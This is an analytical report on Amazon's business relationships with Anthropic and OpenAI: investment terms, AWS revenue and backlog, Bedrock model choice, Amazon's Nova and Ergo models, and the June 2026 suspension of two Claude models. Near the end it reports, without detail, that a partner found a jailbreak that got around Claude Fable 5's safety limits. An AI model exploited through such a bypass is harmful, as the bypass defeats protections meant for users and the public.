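#### What could change the result

These calculations assume that the tasks Ergo fails cost no more to run on Opus than the average task. They probably cost more, since a problem that one model can't solve is likely to take another longer. If they cost 50% more than average, the perfect cascade would cost 6.19 units, and the saving would fall from 55% to 38%.

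Checking is rarely free either. With an otherwise perfect checker, the cascade stops saving money once each check costs more than 5.54 units, or about $7.80, which buys just under eight minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Automated tests are much cheaper to run, but somebody has to write them, and code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A company that would review Opus's work anyway can leave some of this cost out of the comparison.

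The gap between the two models also depends heavily on the test. Computertrends' *AWS představo Ergo, vlastní AI model s otevřenými váhami* (2026) lists other results that Amazon published. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%, so a company with similar work could start with Ergo and call Opus only when Ergo fails. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3% and Opus 61.2%. If Opus again cost ten times as much as Ergo, a perfect cascade would cost 8.87 units per task, only 11% less than using Opus for every task, and most customers would have to wait for two attempts.

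A cascade also needs tasks where a failed first attempt does no harm. A programmer can throw away code that fails its tests. The phone company's assistant usually can't quickly check whether it has explained a bill correctly. If it has already refunded the wrong customer, passing the task to a stronger model won't get the money back.

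## What does Amazon gain from backing both companies?

Amazon keeps part of what customers pay for Claude through AWS, and presumably part of what they pay for GPT. It also rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI and owns shares in both. In 2026 the shares have done the most to raise Amazon's reported profit, but that gain is on paper, and AWS is spending cash now to build data centres for AI.

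### The two deals

Amazon announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026 and an expansion of its existing deal with Anthropic in April. In each deal, Amazon buys shares in the developer, and the developer promises to buy computing from AWS.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as announced | $8 billion earlier, $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones | $15 billion at first, then $35 billion on conditions |
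| Paid by August 2026 | $18 billion | $50 billion |
| Still to come | Up to $15 billion | Nothing |
| Amazon's stake | 14.7% after Anthropic's stock market listing in November | About 5% |
| Promised spending on AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | A $38 billion contract, expanded by $100 billion over eight years |
| Computing capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium |

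A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data-centre companies measure capacity in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips they can run.

#### How much has Amazon paid?

Amazon has paid OpenAI the full $50 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026), it invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June.

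Amazon seems to have been free to pay the $35 billion before the conditions on it were met. According to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met specified milestones or listed its shares in the United States, "to the extent that we have not done so previously".

OpenAI had done neither when the last payment arrived, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. This is plausible, since the new contract let AWS sell OpenAI's models without a legal fight, but Amazon gave no reason. By paying early, Amazon gave up the chance to see first whether OpenAI would reach its targets.

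Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). That includes the $5 billion announced in April and another $5 billion, which must have come from the additional investment of up to $20 billion. With the earlier $8 billion, Amazon has invested $18 billion, and up to $15 billion remains. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports $13 billion invested and $20 billion to come, which matches the position in April, before the second payment.

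Amazon will release the remaining money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, Mint reports. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, so its influence comes from the contracts.

#### What Anthropic has to buy

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036, according to its S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States. If it uses less than $110 billion of services by then, it must pay the difference. Anthropic can't cancel unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

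OpenAI's contract is larger and runs for less time. William Blair analysts estimated that it could bring AWS about $17 billion a year, or 11% of the revenue they then expected for 2026, GeekWire reported. GeekWire attributes the $17 billion to the added $100 billion, but that would come to only $12.5 billion a year over eight years. Including the original $38 billion brings the average to about $17 billion. OpenAI's use of Trainium won't start ramping up until 2027, according to Amazon (2026), so the early years may bring in less than the average.

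### Where a customer's dollar goes

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, that company collects the payment, keeps a fee, and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates the size of that fee. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google and paid them about $351 million for distribution, an average of about 16 cents per dollar of sales.

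The fee may have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, of which 48%, or about $7.8 billion, came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase alone equals about 35 cents for each dollar of sales through the three companies. Anthropic's channel partners also include other firms, so the three companies' cut could be well below 35 cents. The figures don't separate AWS from Google and Microsoft, which may have negotiated different terms.

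AWS probably gets some of Anthropic's share back, because Anthropic also pays AWS for computing. The amount is unclear, since the reported terms don't specify who pays for the servers that handle Bedrock requests.

AWS's share of the revenue from OpenAI's models is also unclear. OpenAI may have to give Microsoft part of its own share under their revenue-sharing agreement, so three companies could split what customers spend on GPT through Bedrock.

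#### Whose revenue is it?

Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. Anthropic says this is correct because it is the "principal" in the sale, meaning it sets the price and delivers the service. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told investors the method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

A company that sells on another's behalf normally counts only its fee as revenue. If AWS counts Claude sales this way, a $1 million Claude bill would add about $160,000 to its revenue at the 2025 rate, plus anything Anthropic pays for the computing. Amazon's figures for customer spending on Bedrock would then be much higher than what AWS earns from it.

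Billing also gives AWS some power over Anthropic. At the end of 2025, cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed. Anthropic warns investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, and that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms.

Anthropic accepts this because the cloud providers find customers for it. Sales through them grew from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it would be hard for any single company to reach so many customers.

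### Why AWS earns whichever model wins

Suppose the phone company from earlier switches its assistant from Claude to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. Anthropic loses a customer, but AWS still runs the model and bills the phone company for it. The phone company's databases and billing software also stay on AWS, and the assistant still uses them to look up accounts.

This extra business is central to Andy Jassy's case for Bedrock. According to 鲍, Jassy said on the October earnings call that customers want to run AI next to their existing data and applications. AI agents then use more of AWS's ordinary computing and storage, for example when they call software tools. A cloud company that only rented out AI chips would miss much of this business.

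AWS does lose if the phone company leaves altogether, or if the winning developer does most of its work elsewhere. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, more than it has promised Amazon and over a shorter period, so its success would also bring revenue to Amazon's competitors.

AWS can be neutral about which model a customer picks, but Amazon's shareholders have more to gain from Claude because Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth more than its stake in OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts Amazon's Anthropic holding at about $159 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, nearly nine times what Amazon invested. Amazon's stake of about 5% in OpenAI is worth roughly $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation that 张 reports, so Amazon has made little or nothing on it so far. If Anthropic's value rose by 10%,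 Amazon would gain about $16 billion, compared with about $4 billion for the same rise at OpenAI.

#### What Trainium adds

In April, Amazon said that Bedrock ran most of its inference on Trainium. Anthropic said at the time that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train Claude and answer customers' requests.

Designing its own chips lets Amazon buy fewer from Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. Suppose, for illustration, that AWS needs 50 cents' worth of Nvidia machines for each dollar customers spend on models, and that Amazon's Trainium chips can do the same work for 30% less. AWS would save 15 cents, about as much as the average fee that cloud companies earned on Claude in 2025, and could keep the saving or use it to lower prices. Amazon says customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor, but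 that figure depends on what Amazon assumes they would have paid otherwise.

Large AI developers also help Amazon improve its Trainium chips. Anthropic's engineers are in contact almost daily with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs the chips, and report how they perform when training Claude. Other AWS customers can then benefit from the improvements.

Having both developers as customers also makes Trainium easier to sell to others. Jassy plans to offer the chips outside AWS by the end of 2027. According to Amazon (2026), its chip business, which also includes Graviton, passed an annual rate of $25 billion in the second quarter.

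Trainium also makes it harder for Anthropic to leave AWS. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", and could make its computing less efficient.

### Amazon's results in 2026

AWS's revenue grew faster in each quarter of 2026. The table gives Amazon's figures in billions of dollars.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
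| AWS revenue | 37.6 | 42.2 | 46.0 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 28% | 37% | 39% |
| AWS operating income | 14.2 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Amazon's total operating income | 23.9 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| Pre-tax investment gains | 16.8, from Anthropic | 53.4, mainly from Anthropic | No large gain reported |
| Amazon's net income | 30.3 | 62.6 | 20.7 |
| Free cash flow over the previous 12 months | 1.2 | −7.6 | −42.4 |

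Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net income also accounts for taxes, interest and changes in the value of investments.

Bedrock grew much faster than AWS as a whole, with tokens rising nearly 17-fold. Customers spent more on it in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. AWS's AI business passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion that quarter, but this was still only about 15% of AWS's total. Jassy said in October that inference accounted for more than half of AWS's AI revenue.

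#### How much profit comes from the two companies?

A large part of Amazon's 2026 net income comes from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* explains that Amazon has to revalue the stake when a major funding round sets a new share price, and that any increase is added to its profit.

These gains came to about $70 billion before tax in the first half of 2026. Amazon's operating income for the first nine months was $79.5 billion, so the investments added almost as much as its shops, advertising and cloud business combined. If tax takes a quarter of the gains, the remaining $53 billion or so is a little under half of Amazon's $113.6 billion net income over the nine months.

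For this reason, S&P Global (2026) treats operating income as the cleaner measure of the second quarter. The gains can also distort comparisons between years. In the third quarter, Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

The gains can also reverse. Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at about $190 billion at the end of June, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). The holding was worth about $159 billion at November's offer price, then about $214 billion when the shares were trading at $111.50 on their first day. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Amazon will presumably have to report such swings every quarter.

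We know roughly what Amazon has gained as a shareholder, but its results don't show how much AWS earns from renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic or from selling their models.

#### How much of the backlog?

AWS's backlog, the work customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered, was $578 billion at the end of September. Three months earlier it was $496 billion (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*).

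Jassy described the backlog as diversified, but did not say how much of it came from the two AI companies. We can make a rough estimate from their contracts. Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion and OpenAI $138 billion:

(110 + 138) / 578 = 43%

The true share could be lower, because both companies have already used some of the services they promised to buy. It could also be higher, because Amazon listed OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements around the third quarter but gave no amount.

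The two companies' share of AWS's revenue is probably much smaller than their share of the backlog. Spread evenly, the contracts would bring in about $28 billion a year, or 15% of AWS's current annualized revenue of $184 billion. Most AWS customers don't sign contracts for eight or ten years, so those that do make up a larger share of the backlog than of revenue.

#### Spending before the money arrives

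Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In the twelve months to September, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, which led to the $42.4 billion outflow shown in the table. A year earlier, its free cash flow was positive, at $14.8 billion.

Much of the spending went on AWS. In the first nine months of 2026, AWS added around $147 billion of property and equipment, more than its $125.8 billion of sales, according to Observer. AWS has to build and equip a data centre before it can charge customers for it, so a large new contract costs Amazon cash at first.

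Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published the results. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, D'Innocenzio (2026) attributes the drop partly to worries about how fast Amazon is using up cash. Jassy answered that customers take up new capacity almost as soon as AWS installs it, and forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also said that operating margins were "rapidly improving on the AI side" (AdExchanger, *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon’s Income*, 2026).

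AWS's operating income supports Jassy so far, at nearly 39% of revenue in the third quarter despite heavy spending on AI. But AWS spreads the cost of a building or a chip over several years, so much of this year's construction has yet to reduce its profit. The analyst Jeremy Roberts told Observer that Amazon could face pressure on its margins if growth slowed.

### Is Amazon funding its own customers?

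Critics call arrangements like these circular. Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI promises to buy $138 billion of services from Amazon. AWS can then report sales that Amazon's own money helped to pay for. If the AI company's fast growth leads investors to value it more highly, Amazon also reports a gain on its stake. An outsider may struggle to tell how much of this growth comes from people who want to use AI.

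Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic can explain only part of the companies' contracts with AWS. Amazon has paid the two companies $68 billion, and they have promised to spend at least $248 billion on AWS. Even if they spent all of Amazon's money there, it would cover at most about 27% of their commitments, and they would need to find at least $180 billion elsewhere.

The criticism is stronger for the early years. If OpenAI spent evenly, Amazon's $50 billion would cover almost three years of OpenAI's AWS bills. For Anthropic, $18 billion would cover about a year and a half. Amazon's remaining payments to Anthropic depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic has, which links the investment closely to the purchases.

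But Anthropic has used less than $10 billion of the money it raised from investors. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was also positive. Customers have therefore paid most of its bills, including those from AWS, which is good evidence that Anthropic's recent spending on AWS reflects real demand for Claude.

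The objection is stronger against the OpenAI deal. We can't give the same reply for OpenAI without similar figures. 张 describes OpenAI as still losing money, so it is more likely than Anthropic to need Amazon's investment to pay for computing. OpenAI also received nearly three times as much from Amazon as Anthropic did.

Even with OpenAI, money that Amazon invests and gets back as payment for computing isn't necessarily wasted. A supplier that lends a customer money to buy a machine can do well if the customer uses the machine profitably. Amazon will do well if OpenAI's sales cover the cost of the computing. If they don't, Amazon could lose both its investment and OpenAI's later payments.

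### The risk of relying on two buyers

Anthropic has to pay AWS the $110 billion whether or not it needs the computing, but AWS will get the money only if Anthropic can pay. Anthropic's total commitments, nearly all for computing, were about $895 billion at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of this falls due within a year.

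Anthropic can comfortably afford its payments for the next year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and its November share sale raised about $105 billion more. Together these cover more than three years of payments at the current rate.

Anthropic's ability to pay in the later years depends on growth. After using all of that money, it would still need about $660 billion to meet its commitments. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, so Anthropic may be able to afford the commitments. But if growth slowed sharply, AWS would be one of several large suppliers waiting for payment, alongside Google, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom.

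Anthropic's own customers add to the risk. Two each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, so they can stop buying Claude much sooner than Anthropic can stop paying AWS.

AWS could rent the machines to other customers if one of the two companies failed. Jassy says demand exceeds supply, and even the previous generation of Trainium rented for more in the third quarter than earlier in the year. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, for example, Anthropic would probably need more capacity, which AWS could supply.

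By backing both companies, Amazon protects itself against choosing the wrong developer, but it has also increased its bet on AI as a whole. If demand for AI falls everywhere, OpenAI and Anthropic could run short of money at the same time, with few other companies wanting the chips they left unused. The value of Amazon's shares in both would probably fall as well.

### What AWS's partners gain

AWS's partners also benefit from a wider choice of models. Ruba Borno described joint selling to Haranas, in which a partner can approach a customer together with AWS and either OpenAI or Anthropic.

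Suppose a retailer keeps its sales records on AWS but sends requests directly to OpenAI. A partner could offer to move the requests to Bedrock. The retailer would get one bill and one set of security controls, and the partner would charge for rewriting and testing the software. AWS would gain a share of spending that used to go straight to OpenAI. OpenAI would probably give up part of its price on this sale, but it may gain customers who buy only through AWS.

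Innovative Solutions built its migration business around moves like this, and Justin Copie told Haranas that it would be "migrating customers in droves to AWS". Copie thinks successful companies will choose models for the work they need done rather than stay loyal to one developer. Each time such a customer changes models, a migration firm can gain another project adapting and testing the software.

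Partners may therefore recommend a migration that brings the customer little benefit. If a retailer's assistant already works well, the savings from a cheaper model might not cover the cost of switching. The partner still gets its fee unless the contract links payment to the result.

On 1 December, OpenAI also announced up to $25 million in credits for AWS customers in essential industries to try its cybersecurity models. Each eligible customer can get $50,000 to use by 31 March 2027, so the full $25 million would cover 500 customers. A partner could use them to sell a trial project to a hospital or power company that had no budget for one.

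AWS may compete with partners for some of this work. In 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in a team of its own engineers who work inside customers' businesses and build AI agents with them. Southwest Airlines and Cox Automotive were among the team's first customers.

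## How do Amazon's own products and models fit in?

Amazon builds some of its products on other companies' models and also makes competing models. Its models are cheaper than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but less capable. AWS could favour Amazon's models on Bedrock in several ways, though there is little evidence so far that it does. The clearest favouritism has been inside Amazon, which restricted its engineers' use of its partners' coding tools until the engineers objected.

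### Models inside Amazon's products

Borno spoke to CRN about Amazon's AI products as well as Bedrock. Bedrock customers name a model in every request, but Amazon usually picks the model in its own products. An office worker who asks an assistant to summarise email may not know which model it uses.

Claude powers parts of three AWS products, according to Amazon:

- Kiro writes software from a programmer's description in plain English.
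- Quick is an assistant for office work. Its desktop app can search a user's email, calendar, Slack messages and files, and can write and send replies.
- Connect handles customer service.

All three are on sale. Amazon said in April 2026 that the number of developers using Kiro had more than doubled in a quarter. At the insurer Allianz, 100,000 people use Quick, according to MarketBeat (2026).

Amazon did not say in its April announcement which features use Claude, or whether people using Quick and Connect can switch to another model. Kiro's users seem to have some choice of model, since Amazon also offers Ergo there, according to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*.

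OpenAI's role in these products is still mostly planned. In February 2026 it agreed to build customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists Ergo and new features for Quick among December's launches, but no customised OpenAI model, so OpenAI's models for these applications may still be in development.

Amazon relies more on its own models for Alexa, its voice assistant. Versions of Nova handled more than 70% of Alexa exchanges by June 2026, according to Clubic's *Amazon estime avoir enfin rattrapé une partie de son retard dans l'IA*. This makes sense if most requests are simple, such as setting timers or checking the weather, because a cheap model can handle them well enough and small savings add up over so many requests.

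### What Amazon's engineers can use

In October 2025 Amazon told its engineers not to use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after assessing it for about six months. It briefly gave the same instruction about Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, but reversed it after a reporter asked about it. A month later, Amazon recommended its own coding tool, Kiro, in a memo and said it did not plan to support any more AI development tools from other companies. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes the memo as a move to strengthen Kiro.

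Amazon restricted which tools its engineers could use, not the models underneath them. Engineers could use Anthropic's technology through Amazon's Kiro, which depended largely on it, but could not freely use Anthropic's own product. By February 2026, they needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production software (the software a business runs on), and about 1,500 employees had backed adopting it, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026).

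Some employees found it awkward to promote Claude Code to AWS customers when they couldn't use it at work themselves. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* quotes one employee's comment that customers would wonder why they should rely on something Amazon hadn't approved for its own staff.

Amazon relented about six months after the memo, making Claude Code available and saying Codex would follow a week later, with both running on Bedrock. A spokesperson pointed out that the two tools now ran on AWS, which suggests that Amazon had been reluctant to send its code outside its own systems. That might explain the ban on Codex, but not the limits on Claude Code, which AWS customers could already use through Bedrock. It seems more likely that Amazon limited Claude Code to promote Kiro.

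Amazon also said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro. This is weak evidence of which tool they prefer, because Amazon had spent months steering them towards Kiro and engineers can use more than one tool.

By October 2026 Amazon's official position had changed. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, told engineers that the outcome matters more than which tools they use. Amazon doesn't cap their token use. However, The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* reported that in May the company closed an internal leaderboard after finding that people were inflating their usage to climb it.

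### Nova

Peter DeSantis runs the part of Amazon that builds its AI models and Trainium chips. In June 2026 he said that the company's own models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). He hoped they would be "in the conversation about leading models" within a year.

DeSantis was talking about Nova, the family of closed models that Amazon sells only through AWS. The second generation, released in December 2025, includes Nova 2 Lite and Pro for general use, Sonic for speech, and Omni for text, images, video and audio. Nova Forge, a service that costs $100,000 a year, lets companies add their own data while a model is still in training (Harvey, 2025, *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025*). Reddit used it to build a model for moderating posts.

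Nova's main attraction is its price. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent about $662 running its benchmarks on a preview of Nova 2 Pro, compared with $817 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025). Nova 2 Pro scored close to the top group but behind the leaders.

The saving can be much larger than that 19%. Clubic reports that Nimbus Therapeutics, a Boston drug research company, got comparable results from Nova at a tenth of Claude's price. The difference may be larger because Nimbus used a smaller Nova model or compared it with a more expensive Claude model.

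Clubic also reports that 50,000 business customers adopted Nova 2 in about six months. Amazon said in April that more than 100,000 organisations ran Claude on Bedrock, where it had been available for three years. Nova has many users, even though DeSantis wasn't sure that Nova 2 was among the most capable models.

### Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, built for programming and for agents that work through long tasks. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). This makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. On Bedrock it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, about a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race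 With Ergo*.

DeSantis said at re:Invent that Ergo had beaten the open-weight models in Amazon's tests but fallen short of the latest closed ones. It scored 65.4 on FMR-Bench, Amazon's own test of software engineering, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro but behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, was more generous, telling ITPro that Ergo was "in the mix on the frontier" (*AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model*, 2026).

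Amazon drew the FMR-Bench tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data. Ergo may still do better on these tasks than on other companies' work, because Amazon developed it with this kind of work in mind. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three public benchmarks, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Kimi cost slightly more per software task ($1.58 against $1.41) and took about 50% longer. A company whose code differs from Amazon's has good reason to test both models.

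Amazon is selling Ergo partly as an American alternative to Chinese models, several of which it also offers on Bedrock. In November a US congressional commission recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards were in place. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, told Khaleej Times (*Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026) that no American company with Amazon's reputation was providing an open-weight model, "so we decided to plug that hole". That would make DeepSeek and Kimi Ergo's closest competitors, though Ergo could still take simple work from Claude and GPT because of its price.

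Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera at Fortune that he thinks Amazon has decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester, also speaking to Herrera, said Amazon often makes in-house versions of services it already offers, and that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". If they are right, Ergo poses little threat to OpenAI and Anthropic on the hardest work for now. DeSantis says Amazon plans to release more models, and Business Standard reports that these will include larger ones.

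### Could AWS favour its own models?

On Bedrock, AWS is like a supermarket that sells its own brand of cereal, decides where every brand goes on the shelf, and knows how well each one sells. AWS could favour Amazon's models through their price, the chips they run on, or software that picks a model automatically.

#### Price

Amazon doesn't have to share the revenue from its own models with another developer, so it can charge less for them. It can also afford to sell them at a loss. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) argues that Amazon's profits give it more room than smaller labs have to subsidise chips and give models away. Wood instead attributes Ergo's price to Amazon developing the model together with its Trainium chips.

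AWS's incentive to push Ergo is weaker than it looks. If a customer spends $100 on Claude, AWS would keep about $16 at the average rate cloud companies earned in 2025. If the same work on Ergo cost a tenth as much, AWS would receive $10 and pay for the computing out of that. AWS would therefore earn more if the customer stayed with Claude, unless Ergo's lower price led the customer to use the model much more or kept them from leaving for a cheaper supplier.

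In Artificial Analysis's test, Nova 2 Pro cost 81% as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so work that costs a customer $100 on Claude would bring AWS about $81 on Nova. AWS would make more profit from Nova than from Claude as long as running Nova cost less than $65. So AWS has more reason to steer customers to an Amazon model priced just below the leading models than to a very cheap one.

Amazon's own models also help AWS negotiate its fee with Anthropic and OpenAI, even if few customers choose Amazon's models, because both companies know that AWS has something else to sell.

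#### Chips

In Amazon's *5 things to know about Peter DeSantis*, DeSantis says that the company's investment in chips can make its models faster and cheaper to build, and that its model researchers will influence future chips.

Ergo was the first model to benefit from Trainium3SR, AWS's new system for fast inference. Ergo normally produces about 400 tokens a second on Bedrock, but it reaches 2,200 in a limited preview of "Turbo" mode. At that speed, a coding agent would write 10,000 tokens in about five seconds instead of 25. Some programmers who wait on agents all day might choose Ergo over a better model for its speed.

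AWS says it will add capacity over the next few months and adapt more of Bedrock's models to the system. How soon it adapts Claude and GPT will be a fairly good test of whether it treats suppliers equally, although some models may be harder to fit on the chips than others. Claude also runs on the ordinary Trainium chips, so Amazon is not the only company that benefits from them.

#### Automatic selection

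When a customer names a model, AWS can't substitute its own without breaking its promise. AWS has more influence when software chooses the model. Smart routing looks for the cheapest adequate model, so if it ever chooses between suppliers, Ergo would be chosen for many requests on price alone, even if AWS had set up the software fairly.

Bias would be hard to spot because it would lie in the judgement of which models are good enough. AWS could judge Ergo slightly too generously, and the customer would see a lower bill and perhaps a few more poor answers. No evidence has emerged that AWS does this.

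Products such as Quick raise a similar problem. If Amazon replaced Claude with a cheaper model of its own in one of their features, it would keep the savings, and many users would notice only if the answers got worse.

#### Why AWS might hold back

AWS loses business if customers stop trusting it to treat other companies' models fairly. A company that came to Bedrock for Claude can buy Claude from Google or Microsoft instead, and it may move its databases there too. OpenAI and Anthropic could also respond to unfair treatment by giving other clouds new models sooner. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it would also lose as an investor if it damaged Anthropic's sales.

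Much of what AWS has done fits this. DeSantis told customers on stage that the best closed models beat Ergo, which suggests that AWS isn't trying to lure them away from those models. Ergo works with Codex and Claude Code as well as Kiro. At the same conference, Sam Altman said OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.2 Cyber on Bedrock the day it launches.

Ergo's licence is more restrictive. ABC Money reports that it limits reselling of the model by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Google and Microsoft would probably need Amazon's agreement to sell Ergo the way AWS sells other companies' models.

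Amazon's roles can also conflict outside Bedrock. In June 2026, The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models before the US government acted against the company. Jassy may have been worried about safety, and Amazon's large stake in Anthropic gave him a reason not to harm it. But Amazon also sells its own models, and few suppliers in Anthropic's position would be comfortable with that.

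The dispute over Kiro is the best evidence for both sides of the argument. Amazon favoured its own product over those of companies it had invested in or signed large contracts with, but it backed down after its staff complained. They could complain because they knew which tools they were missing. Bedrock customers can also compare prices and speeds, so AWS would find it hard to hide favouritism there. Fear of losing customers' trust restrains AWS much less when it offers a router or an office assistant, because customers may never learn which models it passed over.

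## What does a choice of models on one cloud protect a customer from?

Having several models on AWS protects a customer when one of them disappears, gets overloaded or becomes too expensive, as long as the customer has tested a replacement. It doesn't help when AWS itself fails, and it does little to make AWS easier to leave. For customers who want to leave, it helps more that Microsoft and Google sell some of the same models.

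### A model disappears

On Friday 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

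That night, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Lawfare reported in October that access returned on 1 July, so customers went without the models for 19 days.

A company using Fable 5 on Bedrock had two obvious alternatives. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still running, and AWS had made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generally available eleven days earlier. Opus was probably easier to switch to because it accepts the same request format and comes from the same developer. For most customers, Anthropic's other models were therefore likely more useful than a second supplier.

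AWS doesn't seem to have published figures on how many customers switched, or to which models. Few customers can have depended heavily on Fable 5, because Anthropic had launched it only that month. The withdrawal of a model that companies had used for a year would be a much harder test of whether a choice of models protects them.

Access to OpenAI's models would have mattered more if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. Buying Claude from a second cloud would not have helped, because Anthropic disabled the two models everywhere. Even a second supplier gives limited protection against governments. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. No supplier can switch off an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded, although a government could still ban its use.

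Amazon helped set off the withdrawal, according to Fortune (2026), which traced the order to a warning from the company. David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safety limits. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon may have been right to report the flaw, but some AWS customers lost a model partly because of what AWS's parent company told the government.

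Future orders could also create extra work for customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If so, the phone company might have to block some of its call-centre staff from using a model.

#### Preparing a replacement

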